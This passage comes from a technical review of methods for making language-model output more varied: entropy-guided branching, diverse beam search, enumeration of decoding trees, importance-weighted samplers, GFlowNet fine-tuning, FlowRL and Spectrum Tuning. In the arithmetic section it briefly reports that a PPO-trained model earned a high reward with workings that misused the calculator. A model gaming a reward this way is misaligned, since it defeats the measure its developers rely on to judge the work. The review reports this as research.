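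Flat distributions in earlier layers are weak evidence of hidden alternatives, since those layers may not have finished computing the next token. Two of the team's own tests support this reading. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking sampled from the mixture at every reasoning step, its single-attempt accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.6%. Without the filter from the final layer, most outputs ran to the length limit. The earlier layers may contain useful alternatives, but the final layer is needed to identify them.

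### Eight wordings of one idea

Entropy is measured over strings, and many strings can express the same answer. Suppose B's eight answers are rewordings of a single idea. Each token then leads to one idea, so an even spread over ideas gives A a probability of one half. The myopic decoder would do this, while the decoder that used future entropy would mostly produce paraphrases of B's idea. Looking ahead can make the problem worse, because the number of possible wordings grows with every extra token.

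Wei and colleagues point out that entropy can be high before a word like "the", where the uncertainty is about grammar and not about the next step in the reasoning. Entropy-Tree therefore branches at a high-entropy position only if the most probable token also has a high attention weight on some earlier token. Zeng and colleagues claim more broadly that token-level randomness produces mostly superficial variation.

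Karouzos and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 support the worry, since post-training made the wording of stories more varied but moved the stories' embeddings closer together. The comparison with OverRIDE is a more direct test, because one method penalizes tokens and the other penalizes hidden vectors. Penalizing hidden vectors worked better on both tasks, though only slightly better on stories.

Token entropy still has some value as a guide to where to branch. When Wei and colleagues branched equally often but at random positions, the results on MATH-500 were clearly worse than when they branched at high-entropy positions. Those positions seem to include many of the points where solutions diverge, but they often mark mere differences in wording. This is tolerable when a solver can check 20 solutions and discard the duplicates. It is a problem for someone who wants one random answer, because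 every extra wording of an idea raises that idea's probability.

### Loops within a single text

A stronger objection is that no rule based on token probabilities can reliably prevent collapse. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) argues this about collapse within one long text, where the text starts to repeat itself. A model that always names Valparaíso repeats itself across replies, not within a single reply.

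Their best evidence that falling entropy is not the whole cause of loops comes from a test that holds entropy constant. At every step, the decoder adjusts the temperature until the next-token entropy reaches a fixed target. With a target of 1 nat, or about 2.7 effective options per step, only about 5% of the texts avoided collapse.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii's remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, instead changes the vectors that a transformer stores for every earlier token and uses at each step. It finds directions in which these vectors barely change from one token to the next, and weakens the vectors' components in those directions. In 1,000-token continuations of a text about Heidegger by Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised the share that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7, and from 5% to 33% at the 1-nat target.

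The improvement is large where there is little randomness, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Temperature works on probabilities alone, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 under ordinary decoding increased the share of 4,000-token texts without collapse from 6% to 55%. Reinforced Mode Regulation reached 99% at a temperature of 1.0. The main comparison included only one rival decoding rule, typical sampling, so the experiments don't rule out methods that look ahead or penalise repetition.

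The test for collapse also uses only probabilities. Du and Tanaka-Ishii record the model's next-token log-probabilities at every step and estimate how many dimensions the resulting sequence fills. They count a text as collapsed if the estimate is 8 or below. A decoder could therefore detect this kind of collapse from past probabilities, without access to the model's memory, but it would still need a way to escape the loop.

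## Listing the branches of the decoding tree without repeats

Decoders that seek entropy still pick tokens at random, so they can return an answer that the user already has. The cost of such repeats follows from the probabilities of the answers. If an answer has probability *p*, then *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up each answer's chance of appearing at least once gives

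expected number of distinct answers = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each. A hundred draws contain about 10 different answers on average. A thousand draws contain about 64 of the 101, and about 900 of those draws give the most likely answer. A 95% chance of seeing one particular rare answer takes about 3,000 draws, because (0.999)ⁿ, the chance of missing it in n draws, must fall to 0.05. For an answer with a probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 draws, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*.

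Repeated sampling is a slow way to collect every answer, even when all answers are equally likely. Collecting all *k* answers takes about *k* × (ln *k* + 0.58) draws on average, so 1,000 answers take about 7,500 draws. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) applies this coupon collector problem to language models.

Sampling also doesn't show when every answer has been found. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) borrows the Good–Turing estimate from the study of unseen species. This estimate uses the share of draws whose answer has appeared only once as the total probability of the answers not yet seen. If 12 of 100 draws gave such answers, the unseen answers probably have a total probability of about 12%.

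A program could avoid repeats by treating the possible texts as a tree, with one branch for each possible next token and one leaf for each finished answer, and visiting every leaf once.

### Earlier ways to decode a set

Beam search already explores such a tree, but its results tend to be near-copies. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divided the beams into groups and made each group avoid the choices of the groups before it. Ordinary beam search scores a partial answer by its log-probability. Their method adds a term for difference:

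score = ln p(partial answer) + λ × (dissimilarity to the earlier groups)

In the version that worked best in the paper's experiments, a token's score drops by λ for each earlier group that chose it at the same step. If we decode the dessert table from the start with one beam per group, the first group returns "chocolate cake". With λ = 0.5, the score of "chocolate" drops by 0.5 for the second group, which is enough to make it start with "apple". With λ = 0.2, the penalty is too small to change either token, so the second group also returns "chocolate cake".

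In practice, diverse beam search can return the same answer several times. *Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021) shows a case where it translated one German sentence five times and returned "But telling the truth is not a crime" four times. In Ippolito and colleagues' dialogue test, ten replies from diverse beam search had fewer distinct word pairs, as a share of the words produced, than ten from ordinary beam search (37% compared with 45%). Iterative beam search, which runs several searches and prevents each one from revisiting partial answers from earlier searches, reached 74%.

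Meister and colleagues replaced the sum of separate scores with a score for the whole set. At each step, their search looks for the set *Y* of partial answers with the largest

ln det(D + *w*K)

D is a table with the candidates' probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, K contains their pairwise similarities, and *w* sets how much similarity matters. For two candidates, the determinant is

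(*p*₁ + *w*)(*p*₂ + *w*) − (*ws*)²

where *s* is their similarity. At *w* = 0 this is just the product of the probabilities, which gives ordinary beam search. At *w* = 0.5, two candidates with probabilities of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9 score 0.44. Pairing one of them with an unrelated candidate of probability 0.25 scores 0.60, so the search prefers the more varied pair.

For sets of 20 German–English translations of similar quality, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.19 with determinantal beam search and 0.16 with diverse beam search. Determinantal beam search produced five different translations of the sentence about truth, but two of them, "But telling the truth isn't a crime" and "But to tell the truth is not a crime", mean the same thing. The search varied the wording because its similarity measure compared word sequences.

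Random sampling can avoid exact repeats without any penalty. *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (Shi, Bieber and Sutton, 2020) presents UniqueRandomizer, a method that stores the tree explored so far and subtracts the probability of each finished answer from every branch that led to it. If "apple pie" has probability 0.36, drawing it lowers the weight of "apple" from 0.40 to 0.04 and leaves "chocolate" at 0.50 and "lemon" at 0.10. UniqueRandomizer therefore samples each new answer from the model's own distribution over the remaining answers.

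### Visiting the leaves in order

Distinct Leaf Enumeration, or DLE, removes the random draw as well. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*. It first prunes the tree with an ordinary truncation rule, such as top-p, min-p or a fixed probability floor, and rescales the surviving probabilities at each step. The search then works as follows:

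1. Write one complete answer by greedy decoding, and record every position where other tokens survived the truncation.
2. Among all the alternatives recorded so far, pick the branch with the highest probability, counted from the start of the answer.
3. Finish that branch greedily, and record the new alternatives along the way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree has no unvisited branches or the budget runs out.

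Li and colleagues' usual floor of 0.05 removes only "apple juice" from the dessert tree. DLE starts with the greedy answer, "chocolate cake". It then takes the largest open branch, "apple" at 0.40, which leads to "apple pie". Next come "chocolate mousse" at 0.20 and "lemon" at 0.10, which leads to "lemon tart". Four more visits complete the list.

To measure progress, Li and colleagues add up the probabilities of the distinct answers found, under the truncated distribution. They call the sum coverage, but it is a share of probability and not of answers, so "covered probability" is a clearer name. The four desserts above have a covered probability of 0.89. For *k* random draws, its expected value is

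Σ Q(*y*) × [1 − (1 − Q(*y*))ᵏ]

where Q(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* in the pruned tree. Four draws give 0.63 on average. Eight visits list the whole tree, whereas random draws would need more than 100 on average, because "lemon juice" alone turns up only once in 100.

Covered probability also shows how much probability remains unvisited. If the visited leaves add up to 0.98, no unvisited leaf can have a probability above 0.02. A sampler that checks only for repeats has to estimate the remaining probability.

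Covered probability is highest when the *k* answers are the *k* most probable ones, but DLE isn't guaranteed to find those. For example, it would choose a branch with a probability of 0.3 over one with a probability of 0.2, even if the first splits into 100 equally likely answers and the second leads to only one. The visit would then add 0.003 to the covered probability instead of 0.2.

Listing also gives bad answers more weight than sampling does. The two drinks left in the pruned tree together have 6% of the probability, so a sampler would rarely return them, but they make up a quarter of the list. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' measure of precision ignores how likely each bad token is, so it suits listing better than sampling.

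### The order of exploration

Li and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next branch, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. On GSM8K's school maths problems, voting over eight answers per problem gave 44.1% accuracy when the rule took the most probable branch and 44.4% when it took the earliest open position. Taking the deepest position gave only 34.1%, barely above its 33.8% with two answers. Branching that late changes only the last few words of a solution, so the new leaves rarely have a new result.

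Some early branches also produce nothing new, because the model swaps one word and then continues as before. DLE therefore abandons a branch if its first ten tokens after the split match those of an earlier branch from the same point. With eight answers per problem, this stopped 9% of branches. When the team let these branches finish, 86% reached the same final answer as the earlier branch, but only 17% matched it word for word. The rule saves computation but loses a different final answer in about one in seven stopped branches.

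### Reusing shared openings

A tree search can avoid generating the same opening twice, because a new branch can reuse the vectors that the transformer stored for everything before the split. In ordinary sampling, 11% to 17% of the tokens in the generated programs repeated the opening of an earlier answer, and the share rose with the number of answers.

DLE saves the most tokens when truncation is severe. At a floor of 0.45, sampling used more than 150 new tokens per answer to reach about 34% on GSM8K, and DLE needed fewer than 20. Part of this gap arises because Li and colleagues divide by the full budget of 32 even when DLE produces fewer answers. At most two tokens can meet such a high floor at each step, so DLE often ran out of leaves before reaching 32. DLE did generate fewer tokens in total, but a user would be unlikely to draw 32 samples from such a small tree.

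In a fairer test, both methods had the same token budget per problem, with a floor of 0.3. DLE completed more answers and was more accurate, especially when the budget was small. Its speed advantage was greatest when the computer handled only one or two questions at once, because ordinary sampling can already write many answers in parallel with a larger batch.

### Results against repeated sampling

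In the next comparison, both methods produce the same number of answers, so DLE usually uses less compute. The comparison shows the share of HumanEval's programming problems that at least one answer solved, with a floor of 0.05.

| Model | Sampling, 2 answers | DLE, 2 answers | Sampling, 8 answers | DLE, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.9% | 38.4% | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 87.2% |
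| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.2% | 76.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.8% | 41.5% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 78.7% |

With two answers, DLE is ahead in every comparison. With eight, it is no longer ahead for the two largest models, where the differences are one or two problems out of 164. In majority votes over eight answers on GSM8K, DLE does worse than sampling for three of the five models.

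Much of DLE's early lead over sampling on GSM8K seems to come from the greedy first answer. Deepest-first search adds almost nothing to that answer, yet with two answers it scored 33.8%, compared with 26.8% for sampling and 34.6% for standard DLE. The greedy answer doesn't explain the programming results, where deepest-first search did slightly worse than sampling.

None of these scores measures diversity directly. On the one direct measure, the share of distinct ten-token sequences, sampled answers scored much higher than DLE's at floors below 0.3. DLE never returns the same text twice, but its answers can still be very similar because they share long openings and are completed greedily.

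Higher covered probability went with higher accuracy in these tests. Li and colleagues call covered probability a useful heuristic, and later work by two of them, Zenn and Geiping (2026), supports that caution. *When are likely answers right?* compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. A model's probabilities often indicated which questions it had answered correctly, but they were a poor guide to the better of two answers to the same question, so listing answers by probability doesn't reliably rank them by quality. Changing the decoder to produce more probable text didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

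### What the tree leaves out

Any answer that needs a truncated token is missing from the tree. Lowering the floor would restore some of these answers but also make the tree larger.

Different leaves can also be rewordings of the same answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) measured this on GSM8K by sampling several continuations from the same partial solution. Most pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.95. Solutions to the same problem are always somewhat similar, but more similar continuations also tended to give fewer distinct final answers (average correlation of about −0.5).

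Leaves can be merged by meaning, but this takes a lot of computation. To build trees of distinct reasoning steps for 235 competition problems, *BODHI* (2026) used a language model to split about 20,000 solutions into steps and match the equivalent ones. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead pushes groups of beams apart in embedding space during decoding. In its preliminary test, which kept 25 of 100 samples per problem, choosing by probability alone did worse than choosing from different clusters of meaning. The 25 most probable samples included at least one correct answer for 92% of problems, compared with up to 95% for samples from different clusters.

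Output length is the most severe limit on DLE. If two tokens remain at each of 50 positions, the tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves. If all leaves are equally likely, the first thousand cover about one trillionth of the probability. For a story, DLE can only sample the tree's most prominent branches.

Listing branches is feasible for a long text if the model has nearly memorised it. Cooper and colleagues wanted to estimate the total probability that a model reproduces a known passage with small changes. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a beam search that used as much compute as 20 samples found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 actual samples would typically have found none of it.

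### Where a near-complete list is feasible

Short factual answers are the most natural candidates for listing, but even they often have a long tail. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions. When the model sampled ten short answers to a question, 30% to 50% were duplicates. Beam search always returns ten different answers, and these held more than 84% of the probability for 22.7% of the questions. For answers of up to three tokens, that share of questions rose to 30–40%. Ten strings are therefore too few for most trivia questions, though a longer list would cover more.

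A near-complete list is realistic when answers are a few tokens long, the pruned tree has at most several thousand leaves, and a program can reject bad answers and merge different spellings. Examples include US states, moves in a game, category labels and lists of three digits. A near-complete list is unrealistic if the model reasons before it answers and the user can't turn the reasoning off, because every wording of the reasoning adds its own branches.

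The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many chatbots don't reveal, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot to write out its options.

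## Learned proposal distributions

Tree search avoids repeats by recording which answers it has visited. A sampler can also reach rare answers sooner by drawing from a proposal distribution that gives them more probability than the original model does. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each sampled answer by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the original model and *q* is its probability under the proposal.

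For example, suppose a question has three answers and the proposal gives each of them the same chance.

| Answer | Model's probability *p* | Proposal *q* | Weight *p*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| B | 0.09 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.03 |

Thirty draws from *q* contain about ten of each answer. Ten copies of C have a total weight of 0.3, and dividing by 30 gives 0.01, the model's probability for C. Thirty draws from the model would miss C 74% of the time.

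The uniform proposal reduces the variance of the estimate for C by a factor of 50, but makes the variance for A 18 times as large, because each draw of A now has a weight of 2.7. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 largely solves this. With many draws, the variance for A is then about half that of plain sampling.

The weights help estimate how the model behaves, such as how likely it is to answer C. Someone who wants varied answers should discard them, because picking one of the 30 draws in proportion to its weight would again return A 90% of the time. Without the weights, the answers are draws from *q*, so the quality of the results depends on *q*. A uniform *q* is easy to write down for three known answers, but someone has to construct or train one for open-ended text.

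### Steering away from earlier answers

Some of these proposals come from research on hallucination, which aims to estimate the model's own distribution with little compute. If a model's answers to a factual question have many different meanings, it is probably guessing. Researchers measure this with semantic entropy, which is entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. An entailment model judges whether one text implies another, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. Ordinary sampling finds new groups only by chance.

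*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SDLG, an early proposal distribution that generates alternatives by editing a finished answer. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. SDLG uses an entailment model's gradients to estimate which tokens matter most to the meaning and which replacements would change it, and also considers how probable each replacement is under the language model. It then makes a replacement that scores well on these measures, and the language model finishes the sentence. Because every alternative starts from the same first answer, a poor first answer limits the rest, and two alternatives can still mean the same thing.

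Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead compare each unfinished answer with all the finished ones. Before rescaling, the proposal for the next token is

ln q(token) = ln p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

The similarity is the average probability that each text implies the other. With λ = 2, the odds of choosing a token that raises the similarity to 0.9 over one that leaves it at 0.1 fall by a factor of about five. Standard entailment models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho retrained 0.3% of one model's parameters on texts cut off at random points.

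On CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, the method produced answers with more distinct meanings than the other samplers did for the same number of answers. This comparison favours the method, because the entailment model that guides its answers is a retrained version of the one that groups them by meaning. Some of the extra groups may be paraphrases that the grouping model wrongly separates.

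A more independent test is whether semantic entropy, estimated from 16 weighted answers, separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method was best or tied for best in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and behind by 0.01 in the other three. For Llama 3 8B on CoQA, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.74 for SDLG and 0.68 for plain sampling. Most of the gaps are within the margins of error. The method also has to generate its answers one after another, whereas plain sampling can generate them in parallel.

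#### Uneven weights and missing answers

When the weights are very uneven, a few draws dominate the estimate. The effective sample size measures this by giving the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. In the three-answer example, it is 41% of the actual number of draws, and Park and Cho report that theirs stayed above 40%.

Their short answers help because a text's importance weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If a text consisted of ten independent choices, each like the one in the example, 10,000 draws would have an effective sample size of about one. Importance weights are therefore more practical for trivia answers than for stories.

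Park and Cho also subtract a control variate, a term meant to reduce the variance further. As they define it in the main text, this term is always zero because it sums weighted deviations from the weighted mean.

The effective sample size can be good even when the proposal misses an answer. Suppose *q* gives A a probability of 0.909, B 0.091 and C zero. A and B then both have a weight of 0.99, so the effective sample size is perfect, but *q* never draws C, so reweighting can't recover it.

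### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Another option is to train the language model itself to act as the proposal distribution. This requires extra training, but each later draw takes no more compute than ordinary sampling. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method developed earlier to find varied candidates in scientific discovery.

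A GFlowNet is trained to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. Inverse probability scaling has the same target, but changes the reward to reach it.

Hu and colleagues express this as a balance condition between a text *s* and a longer text *st* that continues it with the tokens *t*:

R(*s*) × q(*t* | *s*) × q(stop | *st*) = R(*st*) × q(stop | *s*)

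Here R is the reward for stopping at that point, and q is the model being trained. For example, if "apple" has a reward of 1 and "apple pie" a reward of 3, the model should produce "apple pie" three times as often as "apple". It can do this by stopping after "apple" a quarter of the time and otherwise adding "pie" and stopping. The two sides of the equation are then 1 × 0.75 × 1 and 3 × 0.25, which both equal 0.75.

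Every answer continues the empty text, so if the condition holds for all pairs, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over all pairs of positions in a text.

The condition should hold for any text, so the training texts don't have to come from the current model. Hu and colleagues combined the current model's outputs, outputs sampled at a different temperature, and texts stored from earlier in training. This widens the search, but a good answer that never appears among the training texts still has no effect on the loss. They describe exploration as an open problem.

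#### Random numbers, stories and sums

The clearest test of diversity was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. For an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 3.37, equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 3.5 of the 101 integers. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to below 0.0001, making the distribution almost perfectly uniform. PPO, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, trained the model to give valid numbers, but their distribution remained very uneven because every valid number had the same reward.

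For sentence continuations, the reward was the sentence's probability under GPT-2 XL raised to a power above 1. This is equivalent to setting a temperature below 1 for whole sequences, which makes a model's outputs less varied. The sentences were still clearly more varied than those of similar probability from diverse beam search, even when the beam search used five times as many beams. The method is therefore useful for finding several likely sentences, but this comparison doesn't show that it adds variety to ordinary sampling.

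In a third test, models filled in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for those produced after supervised fine-tuning. The other scores measured similarity to the original sentence, so this experiment measured coherence rather than variety.

In the arithmetic test, the model had to work through sums step by step with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. The table shows accuracy.

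| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The reward was the base model's joint probability of the question, working and answer, which is a poor measure of whether the arithmetic is correct. Training with PPO produced workings that had a high reward but didn't even use the calculator correctly. Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet did better because it spread its probability over many workings instead of concentrating it on one that exploited the reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the GFlowNet is robust to a bad reward than that it produces varied correct solutions.

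The reward also determines which answers count as admissible. As with inverse probability scaling, enough poor answers with small rewards can together outweigh the good ones.

A network may also be unable to satisfy the balance condition. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) gives an example in which a graph network can't distinguish two possible moves, so it always gives their outcomes equal probability, whatever their rewards. A transformer conditions on all the preceding tokens, so it doesn't have this exact fault. But in Dymetman's three-token example, a similar case for text, the model can't represent the distribution it should learn.

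### Distribution matching in reasoning models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the idea to long solutions in mathematics and programming. They used a simpler condition called trajectory balance, which looks only at complete answers. Its loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

(ln Z(*x*) + ln π(*y* | *x*) − ln π_ref(*y* | *x*) − β r(*x*, *y*))²

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training and r is the reward. Z makes the target probabilities add up to 1, and a small extra network learns to estimate it. If the loss is zero for every answer, the model has reached the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with β here corresponding to 1/β there. Distribution matching therefore has the same target as reward maximisation with a KL penalty but trains differently, although papers on the method contrast it with reward maximisation.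 Answers with equal rewards should keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π_ref. Hu and colleagues' model sampled integers evenly because their reward was the uniform distribution and did not include π_ref.

To stabilise training on long solutions, Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probability of each answer by its length. At the resulting optimum, a reward gap between two 1,000-token answers has 1,000 times as much effect on their log-odds. Wrong answers should then almost disappear, while correct answers of equal length keep the same probability ratio as before.

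With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini gave FlowRL's solutions to AIME competition problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. But it scored correct and incorrect solutions together, and even the 32B FlowRL model solved fewer than a quarter of these problems.

Training reuses solutions from a slightly older version of the model, and importance weights also correct for this mismatch. Without them, the 7B model's average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

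#### Replacing the learned constant with noise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether FlowRL matches a distribution. Replacing FlowRL's estimate of ln Z with random numbers didn't reduce accuracy. They also gave the original and random versions an artificial target with three separate peaks, and after 500 steps both produced nearly uniform samples that missed the peaks. FlowRL's gains in accuracy and variety therefore can't come from a well-learned Z.

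Their own method, GFlowRL, has no extra network. For each problem, it estimates ln Z as the average of β r + ln π_ref − ln π over the group of solutions that training already samples. It also limits the effect of solutions that are far out of balance. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a language model rating diversity from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average accuracy in mathematics | Diversity rating |
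|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random numbers for ln Z | 36.2% | – |
| GFlowRL without the limit | 37.0% | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

Most of GFlowRL's accuracy lead over FlowRL comes from the limit on outliers. Without that limit, using the new estimate of ln Z improves accuracy by less than a point over using random numbers. The diversity ratings differ by much more than the variation between runs of the judge, but they still depend on how a single judge distinguishes solutions. Counting distinct correct solutions, as ModeBench does, would give stronger evidence of diversity.

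GFlowRL also trained stably on a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed. Its average accuracy there was 83.4%, compared with 82.4% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues did not report diversity at that size.

### Training on many draws

A GFlowNet needs only a score for each answer. If a developer has actual examples of the distribution they want, ordinary supervised training can fit it directly. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, minimised

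loss = −Σ p*(*y* | *x*) × ln p(*y* | *x*)

where p* is the target and p is the model. The loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the target, so missing answers are costly. A model that learns only from its own outputs gets no such signal.

Zhang and colleagues asked three chatbots for random numbers from 1 to 10 and random first names. Before training, Llama 2's effective number of different answers on the number task was only 2.9 out of ten. After training on the uniform distribution, all three models came close to ten. Nobody had a complete list of first names, so Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 200 names drawn from US birth records. The table shows how many different names appeared in 1,000 draws.

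| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 170 | 442 |
| Llama 2 13B | 129 | 490 |
| Mistral 7B | 225 | 479 |

A sample of the same size from the birth records contained 714. Most of the trained models' outputs were names that were not among the 200 examples, so the models had done more than memorize the examples.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on five tasks at a time and tested on a sixth. Entropy rose on every held-out task, including fruit, African countries and occupations, although training directly on countries or fruit worked much better for those tasks. The trained Llama 2 also wrote synthetic biographies with four times as many different first names and 1.5 times as many careers, even though it had not been trained on biographies. Training a model to make a few kinds of random choice can therefore make its output more varied on other tasks, at least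 in short fields with many possible values.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, extended this to more than 90 tasks, including individual people's survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from numerical distributions. Each training example is a task description followed by many outputs in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so its best prediction spreads its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to narrow down the distribution.

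Spectrum Tuning trained base models and tested them on 22 new tasks whose answers a program can check. When the prompt gave only a task description, 100 draws from the trained Gemma 3 12B contained an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the existing Gemma models. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen3 14B, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without examples, the base models rarely gave valid answers, while the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen gave valid answers but kept repeating them. The trained models also gave the most valid answers when each model used its best temperature.

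Human raters judged which of Gemma's answers to open-ended requests were valid, and a classifier removed duplicates. Spectrum Tuning gave the largest number of distinct valid answers on NoveltyBench. On prompts from Infinity-Chat, it did no better than the base model with a suitable prompt, though both beat the instruction-tuned model. Many of the Infinity-Chat prompts set a format, such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often ignored.

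Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the models matched known distributions, mostly of human answers. Spectrum-tuned models came closer than the base models in 10 of 21 cases, did about equally well in 10 and worse in one. This test is stricter than counting answers, since a model that gave every answer equal probability would often fail it.

The choice of training data affected diversity. Training on 3,900 sequences of ordinary tasks with one right answer gave 12.7 different valid answers in 100 draws, averaged across the models. The same amount of Spectrum data gave 21.8, and the full set gave 36.7. But the trained models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard benchmarks, so they don't yet replace a general assistant.

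### Preserving the base model's plans

Annotation-anchored training, the remedy proposed in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, needs no varied examples for post-training. It treats an answer as the product of a plan *z*, such as a story's topic and setting, and the words that carry it out. The distribution it aims for is

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ R(*z* | *x*) × Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

R is the base model's distribution over plans, and Q* is the mapping from plans to answers in the post-training data. Suppose a base model sets half its stories in cities and half in villages, but 95% of the stories in the fine-tuning data are set in villages. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to set 95% of its stories in villages. Annotation-anchored training should keep the even split and use the new data only to improve how the model writes about either place.

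To make the plan visible, the developers put short tags in the text:

1. During pretraining, a language model writes tags for each chunk of a document, such as its topic, domain, people and location. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the chunk.
2. During post-training, each answer also has tags in front of it, but the loss leaves them out, so the model isn't trained to copy their narrower distribution.
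3. At test time, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

One story began with tags for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, while a typical story from the ordinary model was about a young girl named Alice.

The team trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. To measure how varied the stories were, they had a judge model label eight features, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and averaged the entropy of the labels.

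| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After standard fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Base model trained with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Same model, answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85% of the gap between standard fine-tuning and the standard base model for the largest model (2.5 billion parameters), 73% for the smallest and 56% for the middle one. The largest model lost no variety in post-training compared with its own base model, but the two smaller ones lost some. This may be because training can still change how a model predicts the tags even when they are left out of the loss, since the whole network shares the same weights.

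The same language model wrote the training tags and labelled the test stories, and several of the labelled features were also in the tags, so the method did best on the kind of variety it was built to preserve. The other three benchmarks, NoveltyBench, WildChat and InfinityChat, used average embedding distance, which is a weak measure but doesn't depend on the tags. Annotation-anchored models produced more varied output than the standard ones on all three, at every size.

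On NoveltyBench and WildChat, larger annotation-anchored models gave more varied outputs than smaller ones, the opposite of the pattern in ordinary post-trained models. This is encouraging but tentative, because the middle size did worst on stories and all three sizes are far smaller than current chatbots.

The method maintained quality in the comparisons made. Across temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1, it gave more varied stories than standard fine-tuning at the same quality rating. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for standard fine-tuning. The larger model solved 36.4% of GSM8K problems with the method and 35.4% with standard fine-tuning.

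A controlled experiment supports the explanation more directly. The team fine-tuned 2.5B-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After standard fine-tuning, the variety of topics in the models' output closely matched the variety in the training data. After annotation-anchored training, it depended much less on the data. In a similar test with narrators' personas instead of topics, variety hardly depended on the data at all.

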